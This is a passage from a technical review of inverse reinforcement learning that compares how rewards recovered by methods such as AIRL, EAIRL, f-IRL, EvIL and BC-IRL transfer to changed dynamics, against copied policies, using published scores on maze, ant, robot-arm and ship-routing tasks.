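The third step makes Φ high where the inverse model can easily infer the agent's action. With two equally likely actions and a perfect inverse model, Φ is log 1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the correct value. Qureshi and colleagues argue that the penalty in the last step keeps the policy from narrowly imitating the demonstrations, which makes the recovered reward more general.

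On the disabled ant, EAIRL scored a mean of 348.4 over five trials (standard deviation 43.2), or 81 percent of the oracle's 432.7. State-only AIRL averaged 175.5 (standard deviation 27.3) and state-action AIRL 46.1 (standard deviation 14.4). The gaps between the methods are several times the standard deviations, so noise is unlikely to explain this ranking. The ranking was the same in the maze, where EAIRL scored −7.01, state-only AIRL −8.07 and state-action AIRL −19.28, against −4.98 for the oracle.

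A different team replicated the AIRL result. The state-only reward again beat the state-action reward in both environments, and on the ant it again reached 41 percent of the oracle's score.

EAIRL's own success is harder to explain. Suppose training reaches AIRL's ideal endpoint, where the classifier's score equals the demonstrator's advantage. The recovered reward is then

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + Φ(s) − γΦ(s′),

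where s′ is the next state under the source dynamics. In the three-state world with the goal and the pit, the empowerment is 0.69 at the start state A, where the agent has a real choice, and 0 at the goal and the pit, where it has none. The recovered reward at A is therefore 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 for left and −9 + 0.69 = −8.31 for right. After the swap, a planner with this reward still goes left and lands in the pit.

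Empowerment would remove the source dynamics from the reward only if it matched the value of each state up to a constant. In the three-state world it doesn't, because the agent is equally powerless in the best state and the worst. Empowerment may match value more closely for the ant, since an ant on its back can neither control its movements well nor run. If that is why EAIRL worked, it could fail on tasks where the agent has to give up control to reach its goal. The penalty may also have kept training from reaching the ideal endpoint, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

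Results on the healthy ant give some support to the argument about torque. Qureshi and colleagues' state-only AIRL scored 271.3, compared with 645.9 for the state-action version and 935.1 for the expert. But Fu and colleagues found a much smaller gap on their healthy ant, with 1089.3 for state-only AIRL and 1238.6 for state-action. Fu and colleagues also used a linear function of the state as the reward, while Qureshi and colleagues used a two-layer neural network. A linear reward can easily express "faster is better" and is less able to fit incidental features of the healthy ant's gait, but neither team tested whether this explains their different results.

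State-action AIRL can express the torque penalty but still scored about a quarter as much as the state-only version on the disabled ant, so being able to express the penalty is clearly not enough. The experiment by Qureshi and colleagues compares recovered rewards with each other but not with imitation, because they did not run a copied policy on the disabled ant.

### Other ways to recover a state-only reward

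Ni, Sikchi and colleagues took a different route in *f-IRL*. Their method, also called f-IRL, looks for a state-only reward whose optimal policy visits the same states as the demonstrator, and equally often. It alternates between improving a policy on the current reward and correcting the reward. A classifier compares the states that the policy and the demonstrator visit, which gives an estimate of the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s) between their visiting frequencies. The correction follows the gradient

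∇L = (1/αT) · cov( Σ h(ρ_E(s_t)/ρ_θ(s_t)), Σ ∇r_θ(s_t) ).

Here L measures the mismatch between the two sets of frequencies, T is the length of a trajectory, α is the weight on randomness, and both sums run over the states of a trajectory. The form of h depends on how L measures the mismatch, but h always decreases as the ratio rises. Gradient descent on L therefore raises the reward of trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the policy does. The method needs no shaping term. AIRL's score must distinguish good actions from bad ones at each step, whereas f-IRL compares the long-run behavior that the reward produces. The source dynamics affect that comparison through the policy.

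Ni and colleagues ran f-IRL and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the disabled ant, both with a state-only reward. f-IRL scored 141.1 and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning scored 145.5. Both are slightly above the published AIRL score, so the ant can apparently learn to crawl from a state-only reward without AIRL's classifier or separate potential.

Ni and colleagues ran AIRL on the task but could not match its published performance, so they printed Fu and colleagues' score of 130.3 in their table. They also took the transferred GAIL policy's score from the earlier paper, but mistakenly copied −29.9, GAIL's score in the maze, instead of −58.8, its score for the ant. The error makes the GAIL policy look better than it was, so it does not undermine their conclusion.

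An appendix to *f-IRL* reports a higher score of 232.5, but this is from the single best run, with up to 50 demonstrated trajectories, so it is not comparable with the averages from other methods. (The paper gives the number of trajectories in the main experiment as 16 in one place and 32 in another.) The best run's reward depended only on the state, so it included no torque penalty, yet the run reached 74 percent of the published oracle score. Leaving out the penalty therefore does not by itself limit an ant to two fifths of that score.

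The same paper includes tests without a change of environment, and their results suggest why AIRL failed. With 1, 4 or 16 demonstrated trajectories on four simulated robots, AIRL reached between 0.00 and 0.19 of the expert's return. On the healthy ant it reached 0.00 at every dataset size, while the best version of f-IRL reached 0.82 to 0.84. Since AIRL never learned to run on the healthy ant, its failure on the disabled ant is little evidence about whether its rewards transfer.

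Behavioral cloning also did badly in these tests. On the healthy ant, its ratio was 0.00 with one trajectory, 0.22 with four and 0.47 with sixteen. If such a clone then failed on the disabled ant, it might have failed because it was a poor copy to begin with. Fu and colleagues' use of GAIL avoids this problem, because GAIL had imitated the healthy ant well.

### Is the training algorithm to blame?

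One obvious difference between Ni and colleagues' version of AIRL and the original was the algorithm that updated the policy. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, which is on-policy, meaning that it learns only from recordings of the current policy. Ni and colleagues used soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy, meaning that it also reuses recordings of earlier policies. SAC also gives the agent a bonus for randomness.

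Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that using SAC in the source environment spoils the reward. They attribute AIRL's poor transfer in other papers to the variance of the training algorithm. They also defend AIRL's design with a new theorem, which is much less convincing than their experiments.

The theorem concerns a matrix P. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the demonstrator moves from s to s′ in one step, averaged over the demonstrator's choice of action. With I for the identity matrix and |S| for the number of states, the condition is

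rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

Suppose each state is given a number that equals the expected number one step later. The condition holds if the number must then be the same for every state. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, under this condition, AIRL can recover the true reward up to a constant when γ is close to 1, and they call the condition necessary and sufficient.

The proof starts from a correct equation. If the recovered reward differs from the true one by b(s) and both explain the demonstrations, then there is a function f with

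b(s) = γ Σ p(s′|s) f(s′) − f(s).

If f is constant, b is constant too and the reward will transfer. But to show that f is constant, the proof solves the equation with b set to 0. This assumes that the two rewards are the same, when the question was whether they could differ.

The checkerboard grid from the last section is a counterexample. A demonstrator who takes each available action some of the time can get from any square to any other, so the rank condition holds. But the false reward based on the colors of the squares fits every demonstration.

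The condition can also fail when recovery is possible. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives an example with three states. The agent can never leave two of them. From the third, it moves to either of the other two or stays where it is, each with probability one third. P − I then has rank 1, but the condition requires rank 2, even though the example satisfies Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition.

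Whether the reward can be recovered here depends on how the effects of the actions differ, which P omits because it averages over actions. If every action in the third state has the same random effect, the demonstrator's choices there give no information about the reward, so it can't be recovered. If three actions instead lead with certainty to three different states, and the demonstrator takes each a third of the time, P is exactly the same. But the choices now show that the three states are equally valuable, which determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

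Zhang and colleagues also argue that their condition almost always holds in large environments. They can't observe P in a real task, so they treat it as random. They draw independent positive numbers for each row and scale the row to add up to 1. As the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of exactly 0 while the others approach 1, which gives the required rank. Their simulations with 900 and 2,500 states are consistent with this.

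But in such a matrix every state can lead directly to every other. An ant cannot go from lying on its back to running in one time step, and nearly all entries in its matrix would be 0. The proof allows for obstacles, which rule out some transitions, but only if they affect a small part of the matrix. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also concedes that the condition cannot be tested in practice, because the dynamics are unknown.

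Their explanation of why SAC fails also has a gap. Off-policy methods can correct for old data by weighting each recorded action by π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π is the current policy and π_b is the older policy that made the recording. If the old policy went left half the time and the current one goes left 88 percent of the time, the weights are 1.76 for left and 0.24 for right. They average 1 over the old data, but their variation makes the updates noisier. For an on-policy method, the weight is always 1. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't describe the algorithm they ran, because standard SAC doesn't use these weights.

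*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had instead suggested that SAC's bonus for randomness caused these failures. AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already includes such a bonus, and SAC adds another, which could make the policy more random than the demonstrator and distort the reward. Testing an off-policy algorithm without SAC's bonus would help separate the two explanations. The paper tried TD3, but its gradients vanished during imitation in the source environment, so the test was inconclusive.

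The experiments don't depend on any of this. In both papers, the team used AIRL to recover a reward in the source environment, with either SAC or proximal policy optimization (PPO), an on-policy algorithm related to TRPO. They then trained a new policy on that reward in the target environment, again with either SAC or PPO. They tried all four combinations on three maze changes, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice the normal length.

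PPO in the source followed by SAC in the target came close to the oracle in all five cases, with five random seeds each. SAC in the source did poorly whichever algorithm followed it. The runs with SAC in the target differ only in the recovered reward, so comparing them gives good evidence that the choice of source algorithm affects the reward's quality. That choice may also explain why Ni and colleagues failed to reproduce AIRL, although they could instead have stopped training too early or tuned it badly. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the maze's reward was ready after 4 million training steps, while the ant's was still changing at that point and needed about 9 million. Rewards saved at six points between 9 and 10 million steps all transferred well.

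The result on the disabled ant also weakens the argument about torque, since AIRL's reward was again state-only and the new policy nearly matched one trained on the true reward. Fu and colleagues' lower score may be partly due to their use of TRPO in the target environment. TRPO trained the oracle to crawl well using the true reward, but it may have had more trouble with an imperfect one.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a transferred behavioral clone on the disabled ant, which Fu, Qureshi and Ni and their colleagues had not done. Both the clone and OPIRL, an off-policy method that Hoshino and colleagues published in 2022, performed worse than the combination of PPO and SAC. Zhang and colleagues cite the OPIRL paper and Arnob's 2020 paper on an off-policy version of AIRL among those that found poor transfer with AIRL. They argue that the baselines in those papers were unfair because they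 used SAC in the source or PPO in the target. The ant results appear only as learning curves, without a table of scores.

### An ant with one damaged leg

Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, report a score of 134.3 for AIRL on an "Amputated Ant", against 335.4 for the oracle. The AIRL score is close to Fu and colleagues' 130.3 but does not replicate it, because the experiment was different. Only one leg is shorter than normal, and the team reused the policy that AIRL had learned on the healthy ant, unchanged, instead of training a new one on the recovered reward.

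The score of 134.3 therefore measures copying, and it is 40 percent of the oracle's. An ant with one bad leg can still use enough of the old gait to move forward. When the same team doubled the length of all four legs, the copied AIRL policy scored −11.6, against 142.9 for the oracle. Whether copying fails on a changed body evidently depends on how much of the old movement the new body can still use.

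Their own method splits the policy into several sub-policies, called options, each with its own reward. It scored 167.1 on the Amputated Ant with four options and 122.6 with two, the latter below plain AIRL. On the long-legged ant, neither version scored above 4.7. These results help compare ways of copying, but they do not test whether a recovered reward transfers.

### Which scores are comparable

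The table lists the published scores for the ant with two disabled legs. All are averages except the one marked as a best run.

| Study | Method | Score | Share of oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Oracle | 315.5 | 100% |
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-only, re-optimized | 130.3 | 41% |
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL, state-action, re-optimized | −41.4 | – |
| Fu and colleagues | GAN-GCL, state-only, re-optimized | −43.4 | – |
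| Fu and colleagues | GAN-GCL, state-action, re-optimized | −44.8 | – |
| Fu and colleagues | GAIL, policy transferred | −58.8 | – |
| Qureshi and colleagues | Oracle | 432.7 | 100% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | EAIRL, state-action, re-optimized | 348.4 | 81% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-only, re-optimized | 175.5 | 41% |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL, state-action, re-optimized | 46.1 | 11% |
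| *f-IRL* | Maximum-entropy, state-only, re-optimized | 145.5 | 46%* |
| *f-IRL* | f-IRL, state-only, re-optimized | 141.1 | 45%* |
| *f-IRL* | f-IRL, best run | 232.5 | 74%* |

\* Share of the 315.5 that Fu and colleagues' oracle scored.

Comparisons within one team's experiments are the safest to use, and raw scores from Fu and colleagues and from Qureshi and colleagues should not be compared directly. Both teams trained their oracles with TRPO on nominally the same task, yet the oracles' scores differ by 117 points, more than twice the difference between the teams' scores for state-only AIRL. No single scaling factor would make the two sets of scores comparable, because Qureshi and colleagues' expert scored higher than Fu and colleagues' on the disabled ant but lower on the healthy one (935.1 against 1537.9).

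Ni and colleagues used Fu and colleagues' code for the ant, so the two sets of scores should at least be on the same scale. But they trained the new policies with SAC, while the published oracle was trained with TRPO. Their two methods' small lead over AIRL could therefore come from the training algorithm, and the shares marked with an asterisk would be lower if SAC can score more than 315.5 when trained on the true reward.

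Qureshi and colleagues did reproduce the ranking that Fu and colleagues found for AIRL's two versions, with the state-only reward clearly beating the state-action one. EAIRL's 81 percent is the best average in the table, but it comes from the team that designed the method.

There is much less evidence on copying. The table has only one score for a copied policy, GAIL's −58.8, that can be compared with re-optimized rewards from the same experiment. The behavioral clone in Zhang and colleagues' plots also did worse than a re-optimized reward, on a body so damaged that the old gait was of little use.

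## Training a new policy from scratch on a recovered reward

In the maze and disabled-ant experiments, re-optimization meant training a new policy in a changed environment. A low score there may mean that the reward depends on the old dynamics, or that it can't train a new policy in any environment, including the source. Retraining in the source environment distinguishes between these causes, because the dynamics there haven't changed and so can't explain a low score.

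In *EvIL* (2024), Sapora, Swamy and colleagues ran this check on four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid). They recovered a reward with an algorithm built on GAIL, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in the same environment. The new policy's true return was negative on the Ant, and the new policies for the other three robots stopped improving at a suboptimal level.

This failure is less surprising for GAIL, which yields no reusable reward, than it would be for AIRL. But Sapora and colleagues attribute it to a feature the two methods share.

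### Small steps and late policies

Older methods such as maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning solve the whole control problem each time they change the reward, so each round tests what a newly trained policy does with that reward. If the policy behaves badly, the mismatch with the demonstrations appears immediately and the next reward update corrects it.

GAIL and AIRL save computation by improving the policy only a little between reward updates. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the algorithm never tests whether the current reward could train a new policy from scratch.

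If a robot falls over constantly in the early rounds, the classifier learns to give low scores to lying on the ground. Hundreds of rounds later, the robot no longer falls, and the classifier is trained only on the expert's running and the robot's nearly identical running. As it learns to tell these apart, its score for lying on the ground may drift, because the new data contain no examples of a fallen robot to correct it. A newly initialized policy begins by falling over, where the score is now least reliable.

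The mathematics does not rule this out. Sapora and colleagues describe the algorithm as a game over a policy π and a reward r,

min over π, max over r, of J(π_E, r) − J(π, r),

where J is the expected total reward and π_E is the demonstrator's policy. Once π equals π_E, the difference is 0 for every reward. A constant reward then solves the game as well as any other, although it could not train anything.

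Experiments with a different kind of data support the explanation. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) learned rewards for the half-cheetah from comparisons between pairs of short clips, while training a policy alongside the reward. They varied that policy's total practice between 1 million and 8 million steps and kept the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the policy better but made new policies trained on the frozen reward worse. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happened because nearly all the clips showed high-scoring behavior with 8 million steps, so the reward network's training data had few examples of how bad behavior turns into good. They did not find the same trend in small tabular environments.

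The reward the algorithm ends with also depends partly on luck. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) reports that adversarial training makes the classifier's predictions vary widely and its decision boundary keep moving. The final reward comes from the classifier as it is when training stops.

### Three repairs

Sapora and colleagues call their repaired algorithm IRL++. It still takes small steps, but with three main changes:

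- **A buffer of past trajectories.** The classifier trains on the behavior of every earlier policy, not just the latest one. (Fu and colleagues' AIRL kept the previous 20 rounds.)
- **Ensembles.** Five classifiers train on data from five separate policies, and the reward is the average of their scores. If one classifier gives a state a mistaken bonus of 10 and the others give it 0, the bonus shrinks to 2.
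- **Random resets.** From time to time the algorithm replaces a policy with an untrained one. Resets are common at first and become rarer as training goes on.

To see which changes mattered, the team measured the correlation between the recovered reward and the true one on states that the learner visited.

| Version | One policy | Five policies |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Larger reward network only | −0.09 | −0.02 |
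| Buffer only | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Resets only | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| All repairs except resets | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| All repairs except the buffer | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| All repairs | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Resets made the biggest difference. This fits the explanation, because resets keep bringing a beginner's mistakes back into the classifier's data. The larger network did not help, so the original was probably large enough to represent the reward.

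Correlation is an imperfect measure here because potential shaping can greatly lower it without changing the best policy. Retraining is the more direct test, and IRL++ did much better on it than the unrepaired algorithm, though learning was slow on the Walker and the Ant.

McKinney and colleagues found a similar benefit from ensembles in a small two-room world where the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The original policy, which trained alongside the reward, rarely went into the outer room, and a single reward network sometimes assigned very high rewards there by chance. Some new policies trained on such a reward earned almost nothing. With an ensemble of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

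### A shaping term that speeds up learning

A correct reward can still be hard to learn from. If the reward in a maze is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, an untrained agent gets no guidance until it reaches the goal by chance.

Potential shaping can supply the guidance, and the ideal potential is the optimal value function. With that potential, the agent in the left-and-right example needed to look only one step ahead. However, nothing in inverse reinforcement learning favors a well-shaped reward. In the finite episodes that Sapora and colleagues consider, the shaping adds up to zero for both the expert and the learner, so it has no effect on the inverse reinforcement learning game.

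They therefore learn the potential separately, after IRL++ has finished. The method is an evolution strategy, which improves a solution by trying random variations of it:

1. Make 64 noisy copies of the potential network Φ.
2. For each copy, train a new policy on the recovered reward plus Φ(s′) − Φ(s).
3. Score the copy by the area under the policy's learning curve, so that early progress counts.
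4. Move the network's parameters toward the copies that scored well, and repeat.

Because the shaping adds up to zero over an episode, a copy scores higher only if it makes the policy learn faster. The full method, IRL++ followed by this search, is called EvIL.

The search runs for 300 generations of 64 copies, which takes 19,200 training runs per robot, although each run covers only the early part of training (the first 20 percent for the Hopper and the Walker). Sapora and colleagues accept that this makes sense only with a simulator that takes little compute to run, where extra training can reduce the training needed later on a real robot.

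In the source environment, policies trained with EvIL matched or exceeded the expert on the Hopper and the Humanoid. On the Ant, they scored thousands of points more than policies trained on the unrepaired reward. The team also tried the expert's value estimate as the potential, which helped on the Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. The team suspects the estimate is accurate only in states a good policy visits, which would be the same weakness that spoiled the original rewards.

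### Random actions and altered bodies

The transfer experiments used the Hopper, the Walker and the Ant, with 100 demonstrated trajectories for each. In one test, the target environment replaced the policy's action with a random one 5 percent of the time. In the other, Sapora and colleagues tested 10 variants of each robot with randomly drawn link lengths and joint ranges. The Hopper's foot length varied by up to 10 percent either way, while the largest possible leg segment on the Ant was more than twice the size of the smallest.

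The cloned policy ran unchanged in the target environment, while EvIL and IRL++ trained new policies there. EvIL came first in both tests, IRL++ second and behavioral cloning last. Sapora and colleagues describe a "notable decline" in cloning's performance on all three robots when the body changed, compared with both the standard environment and the one with random actions. They give the scores only in plots, so the exact size of the decline is hard to state.

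The test with altered bodies is stronger evidence against copying than the test with random actions, where the clone's low score is partly due to ordinary covariate shift. A transferred GAIL policy might have performed better than the clone, but the comparison did not include one.

EvIL beat IRL++ on final performance as well as speed. The two rewards differ only by shaping, so they have the same best policy in every target environment. Training without shaping must therefore have stalled or ended before reaching that policy. Some apparently poor transfer in other experiments could have the same cause.

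### Rewards that peak on the demonstrated path

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, blame the maximum-entropy objective. It favors reward functions that make the demonstrated paths more likely than all others, and the easiest way to do that may be to put high rewards on those paths and low rewards everywhere else.

Suppose that 1,000 paths are possible, the demonstrations show 4 of them, and the reward function can assign any score to each path. With equal rewards, each path has a probability of 0.001. Adding 10 to the reward of each demonstrated path raises its probability to 0.247, close to the maximum of 0.25. The reward now fits the demonstrations almost perfectly, but it gives the other 996 paths the same score.

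The objective is only part of the cause. The problem arises when a flexible network is trained on a small set of demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues' reward had only a few weights on features such as miles of highway, so it could not single out 4 paths in this way. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) likewise warn that rewards learned from scarce, mixed demonstrations pick up accidental correlations, and that policies trained on those rewards then overfit.

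Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. It has two nested levels. The inner level improves the policy on the current reward by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the outer level adjusts the reward so that the improved policy acts more like the demonstrator:

θ′ = θ + α·g(θ, ψ),  L(ψ) = average of (π_θ′(s) − a)² over the demonstrations.

ψ stands for the reward's parameters, θ for the policy's, g for the policy gradient under the current reward, and α for the step size. Suppose the demonstrator moves at speed 1 and an inner step raises the policy's speed from 0.4 to 0.5. The outer level then changes the reward slightly, in the direction that would have brought the speed closer to 1. L is the usual behavioral cloning loss, but it trains only the reward. The inner step uses the agent's own exploration, so the reward has to be useful in states that no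 demonstration covers.

In a simple test, a point must move to the center of a square, and four demonstrations approach from the four corners. AIRL's reward was high along the X formed by these paths and low elsewhere, while BC-IRL's rose smoothly to a peak at the center. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the original ones. The average squared distance to the goal was 0.04 with BC-IRL, 0.53 with AIRL and 1.04 with f-IRL. AIRL's figure has a standard error of 0.78 over three runs, so the gap between it and BC-IRL is weak evidence on its own.

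With three times as much policy training, AIRL's distance fell to 0.08. Its reward had the goal in nearly the right place but gave too little guidance on how to reach it.

### Success rates on a robot arm

The main test used a simulated Fetch robot arm with seven joints, which had to bring its hand within 10 centimeters of a goal. The goals in the 100 demonstrations were inside a 20-centimeter cube. The test goals came from 25-, 40- and 55-centimeter cubes, and the original cube fills about 51, 13 and 5 percent of their volumes.

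| Method | 25 cm | 40 cm | 55 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL, re-optimized | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL, re-optimized | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL, policy transferred | 94% | 70% | 48% |
| AIRL, policy transferred | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| GAIL, policy transferred | 88% | 58% | 37% |
| Behavioral cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |

In the two larger cubes, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward did much better than any copied policy. In the 40-centimeter cube, a new policy trained on AIRL's reward succeeded 94 percent of the time, against 57 percent for AIRL's copied policy. That advantage disappeared in the largest cube, where the new policy succeeded 34 percent of the time (38 percent according to an appendix) and the copied policy 38 percent. When Szot and colleagues excluded the original region from the test, the new policy scored 34 percent in the hardest setting and the copied policy 42 percent.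 A reward that is nearly flat far from the demonstrations gives a new policy little to learn from, whereas the copied policy has already learned to move the arm.

These tests changed the starts and goals but kept the physics the same. They therefore measure how well a reward generalizes beyond the demonstrated states, but not whether it is entangled with the source dynamics.

BC-IRL also complicates the explanation based on small steps, which make a retraining failure possible but evidently not inevitable. BC-IRL takes a single policy step per reward update and never restarts the policy, yet on the arm, new policies trained on its reward performed perfectly in the source setting, compared with 96 percent for AIRL's reward.

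On a harder version of the point task, with an obstacle in the way, the policy that trained alongside BC-IRL's reward ended at a squared distance of 0.08 from the goal, but a new policy trained on the recovered reward in the same setting ended at 0.62. The new policy trained for only 5 million steps, compared with 15 million during reward learning, which may explain some of the difference. From new starting positions, BC-IRL and exact maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning performed about equally, scoring 0.79 and 0.83.

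Szot and colleagues also trained policies on two handwritten rewards in this task. One gave a reward only for reaching the goal, and the policy trained on it got no closer to the goal. The other rewarded each bit of progress and did better than BC-IRL's reward. So even a correct reward can fail a retraining test if it gives too little guidance.

### Retraining tests in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent test on real data gives a different ranking from Sapora and colleagues'. Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, recovered rewards from 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells, froze each reward, and trained new policies with PPO to reach the destinations of ships left out of the training data.

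Policies trained on the state-only reward from standard AIRL reached the goal in 81 percent of trials, compared with 62 percent for GAIL's frozen classifier, 59 percent for a simplified AIRL that uses the classifier's raw score as the reward, and 9 percent for random movement. Success was lowest among the recovered rewards with the older maximum-entropy method, which solves the control problem fully at every update. It peaked at 38.5 percent, then fell to 17.5 percent as the ships learned to loiter in cells with high rewards.

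Solving the control problem fully is therefore not enough to make a reward safe to retrain on. But the older method also used a linear reward, while the others used neural networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training loop. Even when the team planned routes with the older method's own algorithm, the ships followed the right corridor but didn't stop at the destination, which suggests the reward put too little value on arriving.

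The same study also includes a case where retraining helped. One method's own policy reached the goal only 4 percent of the time, but new policies trained on its reward reached it 59 percent of the time, so a bad policy at the end of training doesn't always mean a bad reward.

Training for too long can also make a policy worse, as it did with the loitering ships. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that policies retrained on rewards corrected by feedback were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policy used during reward learning.

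In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) replaced the neural reward with a short Python program, which a language model wrote and revised until it separated expert states from others. On the BabyAI grid-world tasks, policies trained with one program covering many tasks succeeded 92 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the true reward and 31 percent for GAIL. GAIL had 2,000 demonstrations per task and the programs were based on 8, but GAIL worked from images while the programs used a symbolic description of the grid. In one task with two doors, the agent got stuck even with a correct program until the language model added reward shaping.

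When nothing changes between training and testing, an explicit reward may bring no benefit. In a language-model experiment, *IR³* (2026) reports win rates of 48.1 percent for a model trained on a recovered reward, 38.5 percent for supervised imitation, and 49.6 percent for direct preference optimization, which learns from the same expert's outputs without an explicit reward.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop between reward and policy. They train a model of the demonstrator's actions that also gives the direction in which to change an action slightly to make it more typical of the demonstrator. In the maximum-entropy theory, this direction is the slope of Q with respect to the action, which determines Q up to an unknown number b(s) in each state. The reward is r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′),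 so b adds b(s) − γb(s′) to it, and an error in b changes the reward only by potential shaping. Chen and colleagues choose the b that keeps the rewards small.

Their rewards ranked state-action pairs more like the true reward than AIRL's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.85 versus 0.74 across six tasks. But the final reward network takes only the state and the action as input, so any leftover shaping depends on the source dynamics, as in the left-and-right example. The team trained new policies only in the original environments, where this dependence would do no harm.

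## Randomly generated environments: demonstrations from one set of dynamics or several

Villin and colleagues compared cloning against recovered rewards on small abstract problems, where a computer can calculate the best policy for any reward almost exactly. This avoids the difficulties of training a new policy on a recovered reward. They also varied the number of environments in which the expert demonstrates the task, whereas the maze and ant experiments used only one.

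### Ten training dynamics and a thousand new ones

Each problem has 20 states and 5 actions. The hidden reward is a separate number for every combination of state and action. The team generated ten deterministic training dynamics that share this reward and gave each method 100 demonstrations of 100 steps. They tested the methods on 1,000 new dynamics with random transitions. The inverse methods used the recovered reward to compute a new policy for each of these, while the copied policies ran unchanged.

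Loss is the return of the best possible policy minus the return of the method's policy, so a perfect policy would score 0. Each score is the loss on the worst of the 1,000 dynamics, averaged over 20 random seeds.

There were several types of sets of training dynamics. In a "uniformly diverse" set, any two of the ten dynamics differ by about the same amount in what they reveal about the reward. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some of the ten nearly duplicate each other and others have little in common with the rest. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100.

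| Method | Source of the demonstrations | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning, re-optimized | Several dynamics, actively chosen | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, re-optimized | All ten dynamics in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, policy transferred | Several dynamics | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioral cloning, policy transferred | One dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
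| Inverse reinforcement learning, re-optimized | One dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL's reward, re-optimized | One dynamics | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When all the demonstrations came from one dynamics, cloning beat the recovered reward on both types of set. The standard errors are below 0.2 for both methods, so noise does not explain the gap. GAIL came last, as expected of a method whose classifier gives no reusable reward.

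On the uniformly diverse sets, demonstrations from all ten dynamics cut the loss of the recovered reward from 18.18 to 3.15. RIME (robust imitation learning with multiple perturbed environments), which trains a single policy to imitate experts from several environments, reached a loss of 4.91 without recovering a reward. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the variety of the demonstrations, with a smaller gain from inferring a reward.

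The arbitrarily diverse sets were harder. A reward learned from demonstrations in all ten dynamics in rotation barely outperformed a behavioral clone trained on only one of them, and RIME did worse than the clone. Only methods that selected the environments for expert demonstrations did clearly better.

### What one set of dynamics leaves open

A reward for 20 states and 5 actions consists of 100 numbers. The expert's policy has five probabilities in each state, but they must add up to 1, so only four are independent, which makes 80 across all the states. That leaves 20 of the reward's numbers undetermined, one for each state.

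Cao and colleagues prove that these 20 numbers can take any values. Pick any number v(s) for each state. The reward

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

then makes the demonstrator's policy π optimal in the source environment, where λ is the weight on randomness and the sum runs over the next states s′. The terms in v are potential shaping tied to the source dynamics T, which can mislead elsewhere, as in the left-and-right example.

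The formula also suggests why cloning did better. Setting v to 0 everywhere leaves only the source advantages, so cloning is equivalent to one guess about the missing numbers. Villin and colleagues' inverse method amounts to a different guess. It starts from a reward of zero and ignores any change to it that cannot be tested in the source, which in effect selects the smallest reward that fits. Neither guess uses information about what the expert wants. The smallest reward is not guaranteed to work better in a new environment, and in these tests it apparently worked worse. Villin and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the undetermined part of the reward, but they do not discuss why the clone did better.

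This account is slightly too simple for tasks that stop after 100 steps. A shaping term at the last step has no later term to cancel it, so behavior near the end contains a clue about v. Cao and colleagues prove that a known end point can reveal the whole reward up to a constant, even in a single environment, if the possible paths are varied enough. But their proof assumes exact knowledge of the expert's policy at every time step, and 100 demonstrations give only a faint picture of the last few. (AIRL fills the gap by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, an assumption that the rewards in this experiment violate.)

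The team also tested "equivalent" dynamics, whose demonstrations leave exactly the same parts of the reward undetermined. All methods, including cloning, performed about equally well on these. However, the environments may well have been identical, because the search that generated the sets began with ten copies of one random dynamics, which already meet the definition of equivalence. The team scored this comparison on the training dynamics, so if the environments were identical, a clone would have been running in the environment it was copied from, and the 20 missing numbers would have made no difference to a planner.

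### What a second set of dynamics adds

The left-and-right world shows how a change of dynamics can separate a liking for an action from a liking for its result. Let a be the extra reward, if any, that the demonstrator gets from the action "left" itself, and let b be the discounted difference in value between the goal and the pit. A maximum-entropy demonstrator (with a weight of 1 on randomness) then chooses left with log-odds

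log(P(left)/P(right)) = a + b,

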